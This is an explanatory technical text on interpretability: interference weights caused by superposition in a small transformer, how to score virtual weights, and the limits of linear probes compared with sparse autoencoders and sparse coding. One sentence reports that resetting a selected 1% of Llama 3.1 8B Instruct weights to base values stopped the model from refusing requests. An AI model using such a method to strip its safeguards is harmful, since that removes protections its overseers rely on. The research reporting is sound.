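Suppose a linear path connects m features in one layer to m features in a later one. Earlier feature j has the representation vector aⱼ, later feature i has the readout vector bᵢ, and the path multiplies by a matrix W. The virtual weight from j to i is then bᵢ · (W aⱼ). In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah compares these weights with the ideal weights Gᵢⱼ that the network would use if every feature had its own dimension.

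The simplest way to store the ideal weights is to add up Gᵢⱼ copies of the matrix bᵢaⱼᵀ for every pair of features. If all the vectors have length 1, each ideal weight then also contributes to the connection between any other pair, by the amount

Gᵢⱼ × (overlap of the two earlier features) × (overlap of the two later features)

For example, suppose the network needs a weight of 1 from "cat" to "meow". The vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap by 0.6, as before, and those for "meow" and "smile" overlap by 0.5. Storing this weight also creates weights of 0.6 from "happy" to "meow", 0.5 from "cat" to "smile", and 0.3 from "happy" to "smile". The first two are interference, but the third may be useful, since happy texts mention smiles. Olah noted that connections can help each other in this way, but thought that crosstalk between features was always harmful. The Wikipedia word networks have since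 shown that crosstalk between correlated features can help too.

Better vectors can reduce the unwanted connections. But the table of virtual weights has rank at most d, so some weights must be wrong if the ideal table has a higher rank.

Two connections can sometimes share a weight without conflict, so the weight is not always the sum of their separate contributions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives the example of two features that share one dimension, with the vectors 1 and −1, when the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but the sum above gives 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4.

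### From a pattern in language models to a toy model

Much of the thinking about interference weights came from a pattern in small language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, then computed the virtual weights from each feature to the logits. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Its weights were high for tokens of Arabic characters and spread around zero for most other tokens.

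They then trained a second transformer from a different random seed and found a matching feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Both features had high weights to Arabic tokens, but their weights to other tokens were largely unrelated. Useful connections should appear in both models, unlike accidents of how one model arranges its vectors. Bricken and colleagues therefore guessed that the weights to other tokens would ideally be zero, but that superposition prevented this.

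Testing such a guess requires a network whose ideal weights are known. Olah and colleagues reused the toy autoencoder with a ReLU output, this time with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 2% of inputs. They treated it as a circuit meant only to copy each feature to its own output. The ideal table of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the network needs only the 100 diagonal weights out of 10,000. The other 9,900 are the off-diagonal dot products that produced crosstalk in the rank argument.

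They considered two definitions of interference:

- The first subtracts the ideal weight from the observed one and counts the difference as interference. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2.
- The second removes a weight and measures the change in loss. The weight of 0.8 counts as real because the loss rises without it, and a weight counts as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

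The second definition does not require knowing the ideal weights, so it also works for language models.

Training the toy network from two seeds reproduced the pattern in the Arabic feature. All the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were independent of those in the other. Training had stopped early, which made the weights look more like those of the language model. After full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds. The interference weights formed more regular patterns but still differed between seeds.

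In a language model, size alone may not distinguish real weights from interference weights. Bricken and colleagues also found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, whose real and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions by replacing the copying task with a random table of connections. They present all these results as preliminary, and they had to do some searching to find a network that showed the overlap.

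### Every connection in a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every linear path is an exact product of matrices.

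Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers described the MLP with a transcoder, a network that predicts the MLP's output from its input through a larger set of features (here 4,096), few of which are active at once. They kept the transcoder's prediction error as a separate correction to the logits, so the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

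The inputs to the expanded model are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and the six families of connections have these sizes:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to MLP feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| MLP feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
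| Token or position to MLP feature, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Query-key scores in the four heads | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The original model uses only 2.9 million parameters to determine all the direct weights from tokens to logits, so training cannot adjust one of these weights without changing many others.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers scored each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the predicted probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is the average change in loss from removing the weight, so it is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it worsens them.

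Effectiveness uses the Kullback–Leibler formula from the discussion of the unembedding, averaged over text. For a weight w from a source with strength s to the logit of token j, it reduces to

effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. A large weight therefore has little effect unless its source is active in contexts where its target is a plausible but uncertain prediction. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million is nearly 300 times less effective than a weight of 0.1 to a token with a probability of one half.

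The score for a weight to an MLP feature came from recomputing the feature's activation without that weight, so it includes cases where removing the weight turns the feature on or off. A calculation based only on active features would miss these cases.

Helpfulness also depends on which token comes next. Removing the same weight w changes the loss at one position by

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if token j comes next, and 0 otherwise)

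Suppose sw = 1 and pⱼ = 0.2. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 if token j does not come next and raises it by 0.865 if token j does. The weight therefore helps on average if token j comes next more than 13.5% of the time in such contexts.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps on average. The researchers computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness over a billion tokens, but only for random samples of weights, because measuring it requires a lot of computation for weights that do not lead directly to a logit.

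### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", although none of the three main paths to the logits ranks "E" first. The direct path, which combines the current token and its position, scores "Mrs" highest. The attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. But all three give "E" a fairly high score, and adding the paths together favours a token that scores fairly high on all of them over one that scores high on only one.

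In the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight worsens the prediction whenever it has any effect. If training could set this weight independently, each occurrence of "IN" would only lower it. Its size must therefore come from the vectors it shares with other connections, as a result of either training on other token pairs or random initialization.

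This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight from "IN" is to "T", followed by "E" and then other upper-case endings. For "IN", a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The median weight is a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

This connection runs directly from a token to a logit, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder. Showing that the weight is harmful didn't require deciding which features the model uses.

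### Which weights matter

Large weights can be helpful or harmful. A transcoder feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to a Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, which are ineffective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, although some other harmful weights remain near the top.

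The researchers sampled 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and only helpful ones were at the top. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

They also removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

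| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when calculated with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing 70% of the weights therefore reduces this improvement by only about 0.2%, and removing 85% reduces it by about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

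These results do not mean that most of the removed weights were harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% had a negative average, though many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The positive values added up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones.

The benefit was also very concentrated. About 2.4% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. The helpfulness totals are sums of the effects of individual weights, so removing many weights together could have a different effect.

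### What keeps the harmful weights in check

The weight from "IN" to "utions" shows how a linear path can carry a large error with little effect on the loss. The weight raises the "utions" logit by the same amount every time "IN" appears, but other paths lower that logit enough to keep the token very unlikely. The attention and MLP paths can do this selectively because they respond to the context. After softmax, the remaining error is tiny. If "utions" has a probability of one in a million, removing a weight of 3 improves the loss by only about a millionth of a nat.

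This also helps explain why training leaves such weights in place. When "utions" does not come next, the gradient on its logit is proportional to its predicted probability. Once other paths have made the token very unlikely, the gradient is too small to do much to correct the original weight. Changing the shared vectors to correct it could also damage a useful connection.

Other interference weights have little effect because their source and target rarely matter at the same time. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* recounts earlier work on larger language models that found many virtual weights whose source and target features were never active together in millions of tokens. This suggests that the weights are interference but doesn't prove it, because a strong negative weight may itself keep the target inactive, and the sample may not include rare cases where a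 weight is useful.

Olah and colleagues examined this situation in a toy model with two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. One would expect this from a model with a ReLU output, because features from different sets are never present together and the ReLU removes negative crosstalk into absent features.

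Linear paths can also cancel each other. One feature in the tiny transformer responds to line breaks in repeated blocks of code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. These weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

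The feature's real mechanism uses much smaller positive weights and some strong negative ones. Attention detects the surrounding code and provides similar input for line breaks and other whitespace. For the other whitespace tokens, direct negative weights keep the sum of the linear paths' contributions below the feature's threshold, so only line breaks activate it.

The results from the tiny transformer therefore support the claim that nonlinear steps limit the damage from crosstalk on linear paths. Some unwanted contributions also cancel before they reach a nonlinear step, and others rarely arise because the inputs that would cause them are rare in real text. The experiments do not measure how much each of these three effects contributes.

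### Reading circuits from weights

Researchers would like to read a model's weights as a description of its algorithm that applies to every input. Interference weights make this difficult because a large virtual weight may connect two features that have no useful relationship. This is one reason researchers at Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which trace the contributions to a single output. A weight contributes nothing to these graphs when its source feature is inactive.

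Filtering by effectiveness makes many connections in the tiny model easier to understand, but it leaves far too many to read. Even the weights that account for 90% of the positive helpfulness outnumber the model's original parameters by almost three to one. The researchers suspect that a better score wouldn't help much, and that the problem is describing the model in terms of individual tokens and transcoder features. If many tokens share a role, such as ending a word, one connection between roles might replace thousands of connections between tokens.

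Scores for single weights can also mislead when their effects depend on each other. In the line-break feature, removing only one of the two position contributions would change the activation much more than removing both. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning a joint ranking of a model's components or weights that keeps the loss as low as possible however many of the top ones remain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method selected 1% of the weights, and resetting them to their base-model values stopped the model from refusing requests while preserving its capabilities. However, these were the model's ordinary parameters, not virtual weights.

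Discarding interference weights from an analysis altogether is also risky. They are real connections in the model, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong output. A weight that has no effect on ordinary text could matter on an input that activates an unusual combination of features. Olah and colleagues think analyses of a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

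It is uncertain how far the numbers from the tiny transformer apply to large models. Random vectors typically overlap by about 0.06 in 256 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096, so individual interference weights may be relatively smaller in a wider model. But a larger model also has many more features, and its virtual weights skip over intermediate layers that can alter the signal. The tiny model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

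Another limitation is that the counts for the whole model depend on the chosen features, unlike the result for "IN" and "utions". Some transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too, so a weight that looks harmful for one function of a feature may be useful for another. The scores also omit the part of the MLP's output left in the transcoder's errors. Computing effectiveness or helpfulness for every connection in a frontier model is impractical, so researchers have to rely on estimates that take less compute, such as how strongly two features tend to be active together.

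## Linear probes on superposed features

A linear probe adds a new readout vector from outside the model, whereas virtual weights describe connections the model already has. Fitting that vector to labelled examples lets the probe avoid much of the crosstalk, but only crosstalk that occurs in those examples.

### How a probe learns to cancel crosstalk

To fit a probe for "this text mentions a cat", a researcher runs the model on texts with and without cats and records one activation vector h for each, often at the last token. The usual method, logistic regression, turns a linear reading into a probability

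p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b · h + c)))

and adjusts the readout vector b and the constant c until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method sets b to the average vector of the cat texts minus the average of the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate the two groups better, because it uses every example and not only the averages.

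If other features are equally common in both groups, the difference of averages points along the representation vector for "cat". Logistic regression instead fits a good readout vector b. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why the two directions differ under superposition. If "happy" varies among the training texts and its vector overlaps with the one for "cat", logistic regression tilts b away from "happy" to reduce the crosstalk. Multiplying the difference of averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups produces the same kind of tilt. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this corrected direction, given unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups.

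The size of the tilt depends on how common the crosstalk is. Take the earlier vectors (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", and add noise with a variance of 0.01 to each coordinate. If "happy" is independent of "cat" and the probe's scale is set so that a cat adds 1 to the reading, the corrected formula gives:

| Share of training texts that are happy | Crosstalk from "happy" in the "cat" reading |
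|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.60 |

The longer readout vector that cancels the crosstalk completely also amplifies noise, so training produces it only when happy texts are common enough for the reduction in crosstalk to outweigh the added noise. If the training data contains no happy texts, nothing in it causes the readout vector to tilt.

In d dimensions, a readout vector can be orthogonal to up to d − 1 independent directions. A probe can therefore cancel all the crosstalk in its training data if fewer than d features vary in that data, even if the model represents millions of features. Sentences built from one template may meet this condition, since they may vary in far fewer than d ways. When there are fewer training texts than dimensions, some linear function will fit almost any set of labels perfectly, so only scores on new texts are informative.

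### What a good score leaves open

A good readout vector for a feature can differ substantially from the vector the model uses to represent that feature. In the example without noise, the best readout for "cat" is (1, −0.75). Adding this vector to an activation vector would add about 1.56 units of "cat" and remove about 0.94 units of "happy". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also distinguishes the direction that best separates two classes from the direction in which an activation vector must move to switch the feature.

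Marks and Tegmark compared two kinds of linear probe, logistic regression and the difference of averages, in Llama 2 models. They trained the probes to separate true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labeled the false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions trained on the city statements scored 0.13 with logistic regression and 0.77 with the difference of averages, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap does not appear in every model, since the scores in the 70-billion-parameter model were 0.55 and 0.58.

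A probe may also learn a property that correlates with the feature. Marks and Tegmark suggest that in plain city statements, truth correlates with "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. In negated statements such as "Beijing is not in China", the association correlates with falsehood. Probes trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on the association, and they did better on other datasets. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

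A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues note that a probe can predict a property that plays no part in the model's computation, and the earlier result on random MLP layers shows the same for pairwise ANDs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives an example from vision models. A tuned probe on a network with random weights explained 66% of the variance in the positions of drawn people and animals. A less carefully tuned probe on the trained network explained 88%.

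A high probe score can also be weak evidence about any one concept if most probes score highly. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, probes succeeded in 1,445 of 1,620 cases. But the probe directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the concepts depended on the same digits.

### Five features in a plane

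Some crosstalk cannot be cancelled by any linear probe. In the earlier arrangement of five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle and numbered in order, the neighbours of feature 1 are features 2 and 5. If only one feature is active at a time, always at strength 1, the reading along vector 1 is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 still detects feature 1 without error.

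With two active features, there are ten possible inputs:

| Active pair | Feature 1 present? | Reading along vector 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 1 and 5 | Yes | 1.31 |
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4 | Yes | 0.19 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 5 | No | −0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | No | −1.62 |

With the old threshold, the probe now misses two pairs that contain feature 1 and wrongly accepts the pair of features 2 and 5. Lowering the threshold to 0 fixes the misses but not the false detection.

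No other readout vector or threshold can fix this either. The activation vector for features 2 and 5 is a weighted average of the vectors for the four pairs that contain feature 1, with weights of about 0.19 for each pair with a reading of 1.31 and 0.31 for each pair with a reading of 0.19. A linear probe's reading of a weighted average is the same weighted average of its readings of the individual vectors. So if a probe's readings for all four pairs are above its threshold, its reading for features 2 and 5 must be too.

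The failure is easy to overlook because a threshold of 0 is right on nine of the ten pairs. If features 2 and 5 never occur together in the training data, a probe can score perfectly on that data, but every probe that does will be wrong whenever the two features occur together.

The activation vector still contains the information, since the ten pairs give ten different points. A nonlinear readout designed for exactly two features active at full strength can tell the pairs apart. It fails if strengths can vary, because features 1 and 3 together give the same vector as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62. Sparse coding also fails when superposition is this dense in two dimensions.

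### Testing combinations that the probe has not seen

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this kind of failure in cases where sparse coding can work. In their smallest example, three features lie in a plane and at most two are active, with strengths between 0 and 1. The probe must detect whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. It is trained on inputs that combine features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, then tested on inputs that combine features 1 and 3.

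Suppose the three vectors are 120 degrees apart and the one for feature 1 is twice as long as the others. To be perfect on the training data, the probe must ignore feature 2, so its readout vector has to be orthogonal to that feature's vector. In a plane this leaves only one possible direction, which gives the reading

z₁ − z₃/2

where z₁ and z₃ are the strengths of features 1 and 3. Feature 3 did no harm in training because it never appeared with feature 1. In the test it lowers the reading, and the probe misses half of the inputs in which feature 1 is above 0.5. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A nonlinear reader has no such trouble. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair, so the position of h shows which pair is active and how strong each feature is.

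The larger experiments used random representation vectors and 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active. In the training data, the companions of feature 1 came from one half of the features, and in the test data they came from the other half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared several ways of reading the activations:

- a linear probe trained on the true feature strengths;
- sparse autoencoders, which estimate the strengths in one pass through a learned encoder and rebuild h from a learned "dictionary" of feature vectors;
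- sparse coding of each input, with either the true dictionary or one learned from the data.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size, so the information was available and the other methods' errors came from how they read it. With up to 500 features, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached about 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In one setting with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the figures were 88% and 68%.

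With thousands of features the order reversed, because dictionary learning broke down. The linear probe estimated feature strengths poorly but still detected features well. At 10,000 features, the average correlation between its readings and the true strengths was only 0.07, yet its AUC was about 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) The earlier calculation with 100,000 features also showed good detection despite a large total error.

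### Why the dictionary is the limiting factor

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its feature vectors are wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong features. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary of feature vectors but replaced its encoder with sparse coding. In most cases recovery hardly changed, which suggests that the encoder was not the main problem. The average correlation between estimated and true feature strengths was roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 at moderate sizes for sparse coding that learned its own dictionary.

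The learned vectors had about the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their cosine similarity with the true vectors was only 0.2 to 0.35, and sparse coding's dictionary was no better. One autoencoder activated about 120 features per input, fewer than 1% of them correct. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest readings, activated the right number of features, but they were the correct ones only 3% of the time.

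TopK is also the main exception. With 100 features, its vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and it recovered the features nearly as well as sparse coding did. Sparse coding also learned faster when it started from TopK's dictionary, taking about 5 rounds to reach a level that took about 50 from a random start, but neither advantage lasted at 5,000 features.

More training data did not improve the autoencoders. In the 100-feature setting, sparse coding learned a nearly perfect dictionary from a thousand examples, while two of the autoencoders stayed at correlations of about 0.35 to 0.45 and a third got worse.

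These comparisons make a strong case about the synthetic data, because the same algorithm succeeds with the true dictionary and fails with the autoencoder's. For a language model nobody has the true dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well each method supported ordinary classification. They used eight text datasets on topics such as people's professions, product reviews and programming languages:

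| Model | Linear probe on activations | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

In Gemma, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was only about 0.2 percentage points in either model, over three training runs. More importantly, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so it remains untested whether linear probes fail as badly in language models as they did in the synthetic experiments.

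### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

The best evidence from real text favours plain probes over current sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They compared ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B with logistic regression on up to 128 selected autoencoder features. They mainly tested whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods, and chose among methods by validation score, would gain from adding the autoencoder probes. Adding them slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoder probes also did not help when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced.

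On eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data, for example by translating the text or altering names. Plain logistic regression usually performed better on the changed data than probes on autoencoder features. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", an autoencoder feature for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Removing features that looked irrelevant to the task recovered little of the lost performance.

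However, a more restricted probe can be less affected by bad labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a probe using a single autoencoder feature matched the panel's judgments more often than logistic regression did, even though both were trained on the original labels.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues accept that autoencoder features offer no advantage over raw activations, and they found the same in their own experiments. But they dispute that this makes linear reading enough, because an autoencoder with a poor dictionary is a poor test of nonlinear reading. The synthetic results support them. However, the French test also combined a familiar concept with a different language, and plain probes tended to do better there. Combinations in real activations may be less damaging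 than those in the synthetic data, or real activations may contain redundant information that a probe can use. Until someone learns a better dictionary for a large model, the practical case for plain probes is stronger than the case for replacing them.

### Reading in several steps

Vompa tried to improve sparse autoencoders by changing the encoder. A standard encoder takes one set of linear readings and applies a threshold, so it cannot revise its estimate of one feature after finding another. Vompa's IHT-SAE (named after iterative hard thresholding) starts with the same kind of estimate, reconstructs the activation vector from it, and takes linear readings of the reconstruction error. It uses those readings to correct all the feature strengths, keeps only the k largest, and repeats.

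On the happy-cat text, for example, the first readings for "cat" and "happy" are both 1.6 instead of 1. Rebuilding the vector from these readings overshoots, and the original minus the rebuilt vector gives a reading of −0.96 for each feature. Adding half of that to each estimate brings both to 1.12, and a second step brings them to 1.02.

Another design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. On the same text it would record 1.6 for the first feature and 0.64 for the second, because it does not revise the first estimate. It works better when one active feature is much stronger than the rest, since subtracting that feature early also removes its crosstalk.

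Vompa trained both designs on a vision model, CLIP, and a language model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the models' loss rose when the rebuilt vectors replaced the real ones:

| Encoder | Rise in loss, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One step (TopK) | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Vompa's iterative design roughly halved the damage in CLIP. In Qwen, it barely reduced the damage after 4 steps and increased it after 16, while matching pursuit cut it by more than half. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong activations in Qwen. These may also explain why all the encoders reconstructed about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen even though their effects on the loss were very different.

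Vompa suggests that standard autoencoders fail on new combinations of features because their one-step encoders are limited in the same way as a linear readout, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the learned dictionary. The results in the table cannot distinguish these explanations, because each design learned its dictionary and encoder together. A lower loss also does not show that the recovered features are the model's own.

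### Predicting errors from angles

If crosstalk harms the model itself, the angles between features should help predict which combinations it gets wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this without running the model on the combinations. They estimated a vector for each concept from texts that contained it alone, subtracted the average of similar texts to remove broad differences in topic and format, and computed an interference score from the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors. For a pair of concepts, the score is half the absolute cosine similarity.

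The first experiments used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". The models made more errors on commands whose concepts had a high interference score. The result held after controlling for command length and for how often concepts occurred together.

Lu and colleagues then tested two-step questions. A model might correctly name the author of *1984* and give George Orwell's birth year, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions whose separate steps the model answered correctly. When they grouped these questions by interference score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.86 in Llama-3.2-3B, and two larger models showed similar trends. The method also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

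These are correlations between groups of questions, and single questions are harder to predict. The concept vectors are also averages of activations, and they may be close because two questions are similar or confusing in some other way. Garg and colleagues showed that representation vectors can overlap heavily without causing errors if the readout vectors are suited to them. Lu and colleagues reply that such ideal readout is fragile when activations are noisy. If their explanation is right, the models' own readouts do not cancel all the crosstalk between features that the models need to combine.

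*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained probes on vision models' activations for 10% of the combinations of properties such as shape, size and colour, then tested them on other combinations. Probes did better on the unseen combinations when the activations were closer to a sum of separate vectors for each property. This does not isolate the effect of superposition, since activations can depart from such a sum for other reasons.

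### What later layers can recover

A model is not limited to what a linear probe can read at one layer. In the pentagon, three ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem that defeats every linear probe. Let y be the part of the activation vector perpendicular to vector 1. The combination

ReLU(y + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(y) + ReLU(y − 0.5)

equals 0.5 when y is 0 and vanishes when y is beyond 0.5 in either direction. For the four pairs that contain feature 1, y is at least 0.59 in size, and for features 2 and 5 together it is 0. Subtracting twice this combination from the reading along vector 1 therefore lowers the false reading from 0.62 to −0.38 and leaves the four correct ones unchanged. A threshold of 0 is then right for all ten pairs, so a linear probe placed after this layer could succeed.

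Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse coding, which would let the later layers of a deep enough transformer recover features that no linear probe can read. It is unknown to what extent trained language models do this. They may instead arrange the features that matter so that a single linear readout and a threshold are nearly always enough to recover them.

Comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes offer some evidence, but most of it is weak. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of models and tasks. The logit lens could read the answer in 61 cases, an adjusted version of it in one more, and a small nonlinear network in another five. No method could read it in the remaining five, although adding a suitable vector to the activations still made the model perform the task. Neither version of the lens is a linear probe fitted freely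 to the task, so a better linear readout might have worked in some of the cases that only the nonlinear network could read.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) compared fitted linear and nonlinear probes in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking parity. The nonlinear probe reduced the linear probe's shortfall by at most 0.75 percentage points. This suggests that the tested layers held little information that only a nonlinear probe could read, but these networks track far fewer features than a language model does. The paper also found that removing a probe's direction could change a network's behaviour without erasing the information the probe had detected, so a network can hold the same information in more than one direction.

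### Probes on new kinds of data

Unseen combinations are one case of a wider problem, in which the data change after the researcher fits the probe. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on, especially for long answers. New probes trained on each dataset still worked well, so the information remained linearly readable, but in a different direction. Crosstalk could cause this, since the best readout vector depends on which features vary, but so could a change in how the model represents correctness.

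*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Long inputs may cause more crosstalk because attention merges features from many tokens, but the language models themselves also perform poorly on such inputs.

Other probes have transferred well between models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from each one. The direction that separated harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the original set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If a feature's vector rotates by 35 degrees and keeps its length, a readout along the old direction still gets about 82% of the signal, which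 is often enough to rank the examples correctly.

*Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has matched the wrong items in its prompt. It froze the probes, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference in the prompt. Under each change, the probes still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, in all six models. Robustness therefore varies with the task and the kind of change, so a failure in one setting does not mean that probes fail in general.

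A probe's direction may still be useful on new data when its scale is wrong. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to locate objects in one style of drawing and tested them in another. The average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the readings still ranked positions fairly well. But their scale was so far off that, without adjustment, they were much less accurate than guessing the average position every time. After a rescaling fitted to the new style, they explained 16% of the variance when transferring one way between the styles and 31% the other way.

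### How to probe with care

A researcher can reduce these problems before fitting a probe by choosing training texts in which the target feature sometimes appears without the features that usually accompany it, and vice versa. Adding negated statements did this for the truth probes. The training set should also include features that are rare in ordinary text but likely to matter where the probe will be used, because fitting will otherwise do little to cancel their crosstalk.

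Testing a probe requires holding out whole combinations of features. A random split of the texts usually leaves every common combination in both halves, so it would not reveal the probe's failure in the three-feature example. To look for the worst cases, a researcher can find the features whose vectors contribute most to the probe's reading, then write texts that contain several of them but not the target. Estimates of those vectors may be poor, but running the probe on the texts still tests it directly.

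A report on a probe should include its threshold and the raw readings for each combination of features, as well as an overall score. In the pentagon, the reading along vector 1 has an AUC of 0.92 over the ten pairs, but one pair always causes a false detection, which can't be seen from the AUC alone. AUC also doesn't account for how rare a feature is. If a feature is present in one text in a thousand and the probe wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it will produce about ten false alarms for every text that contains the feature.

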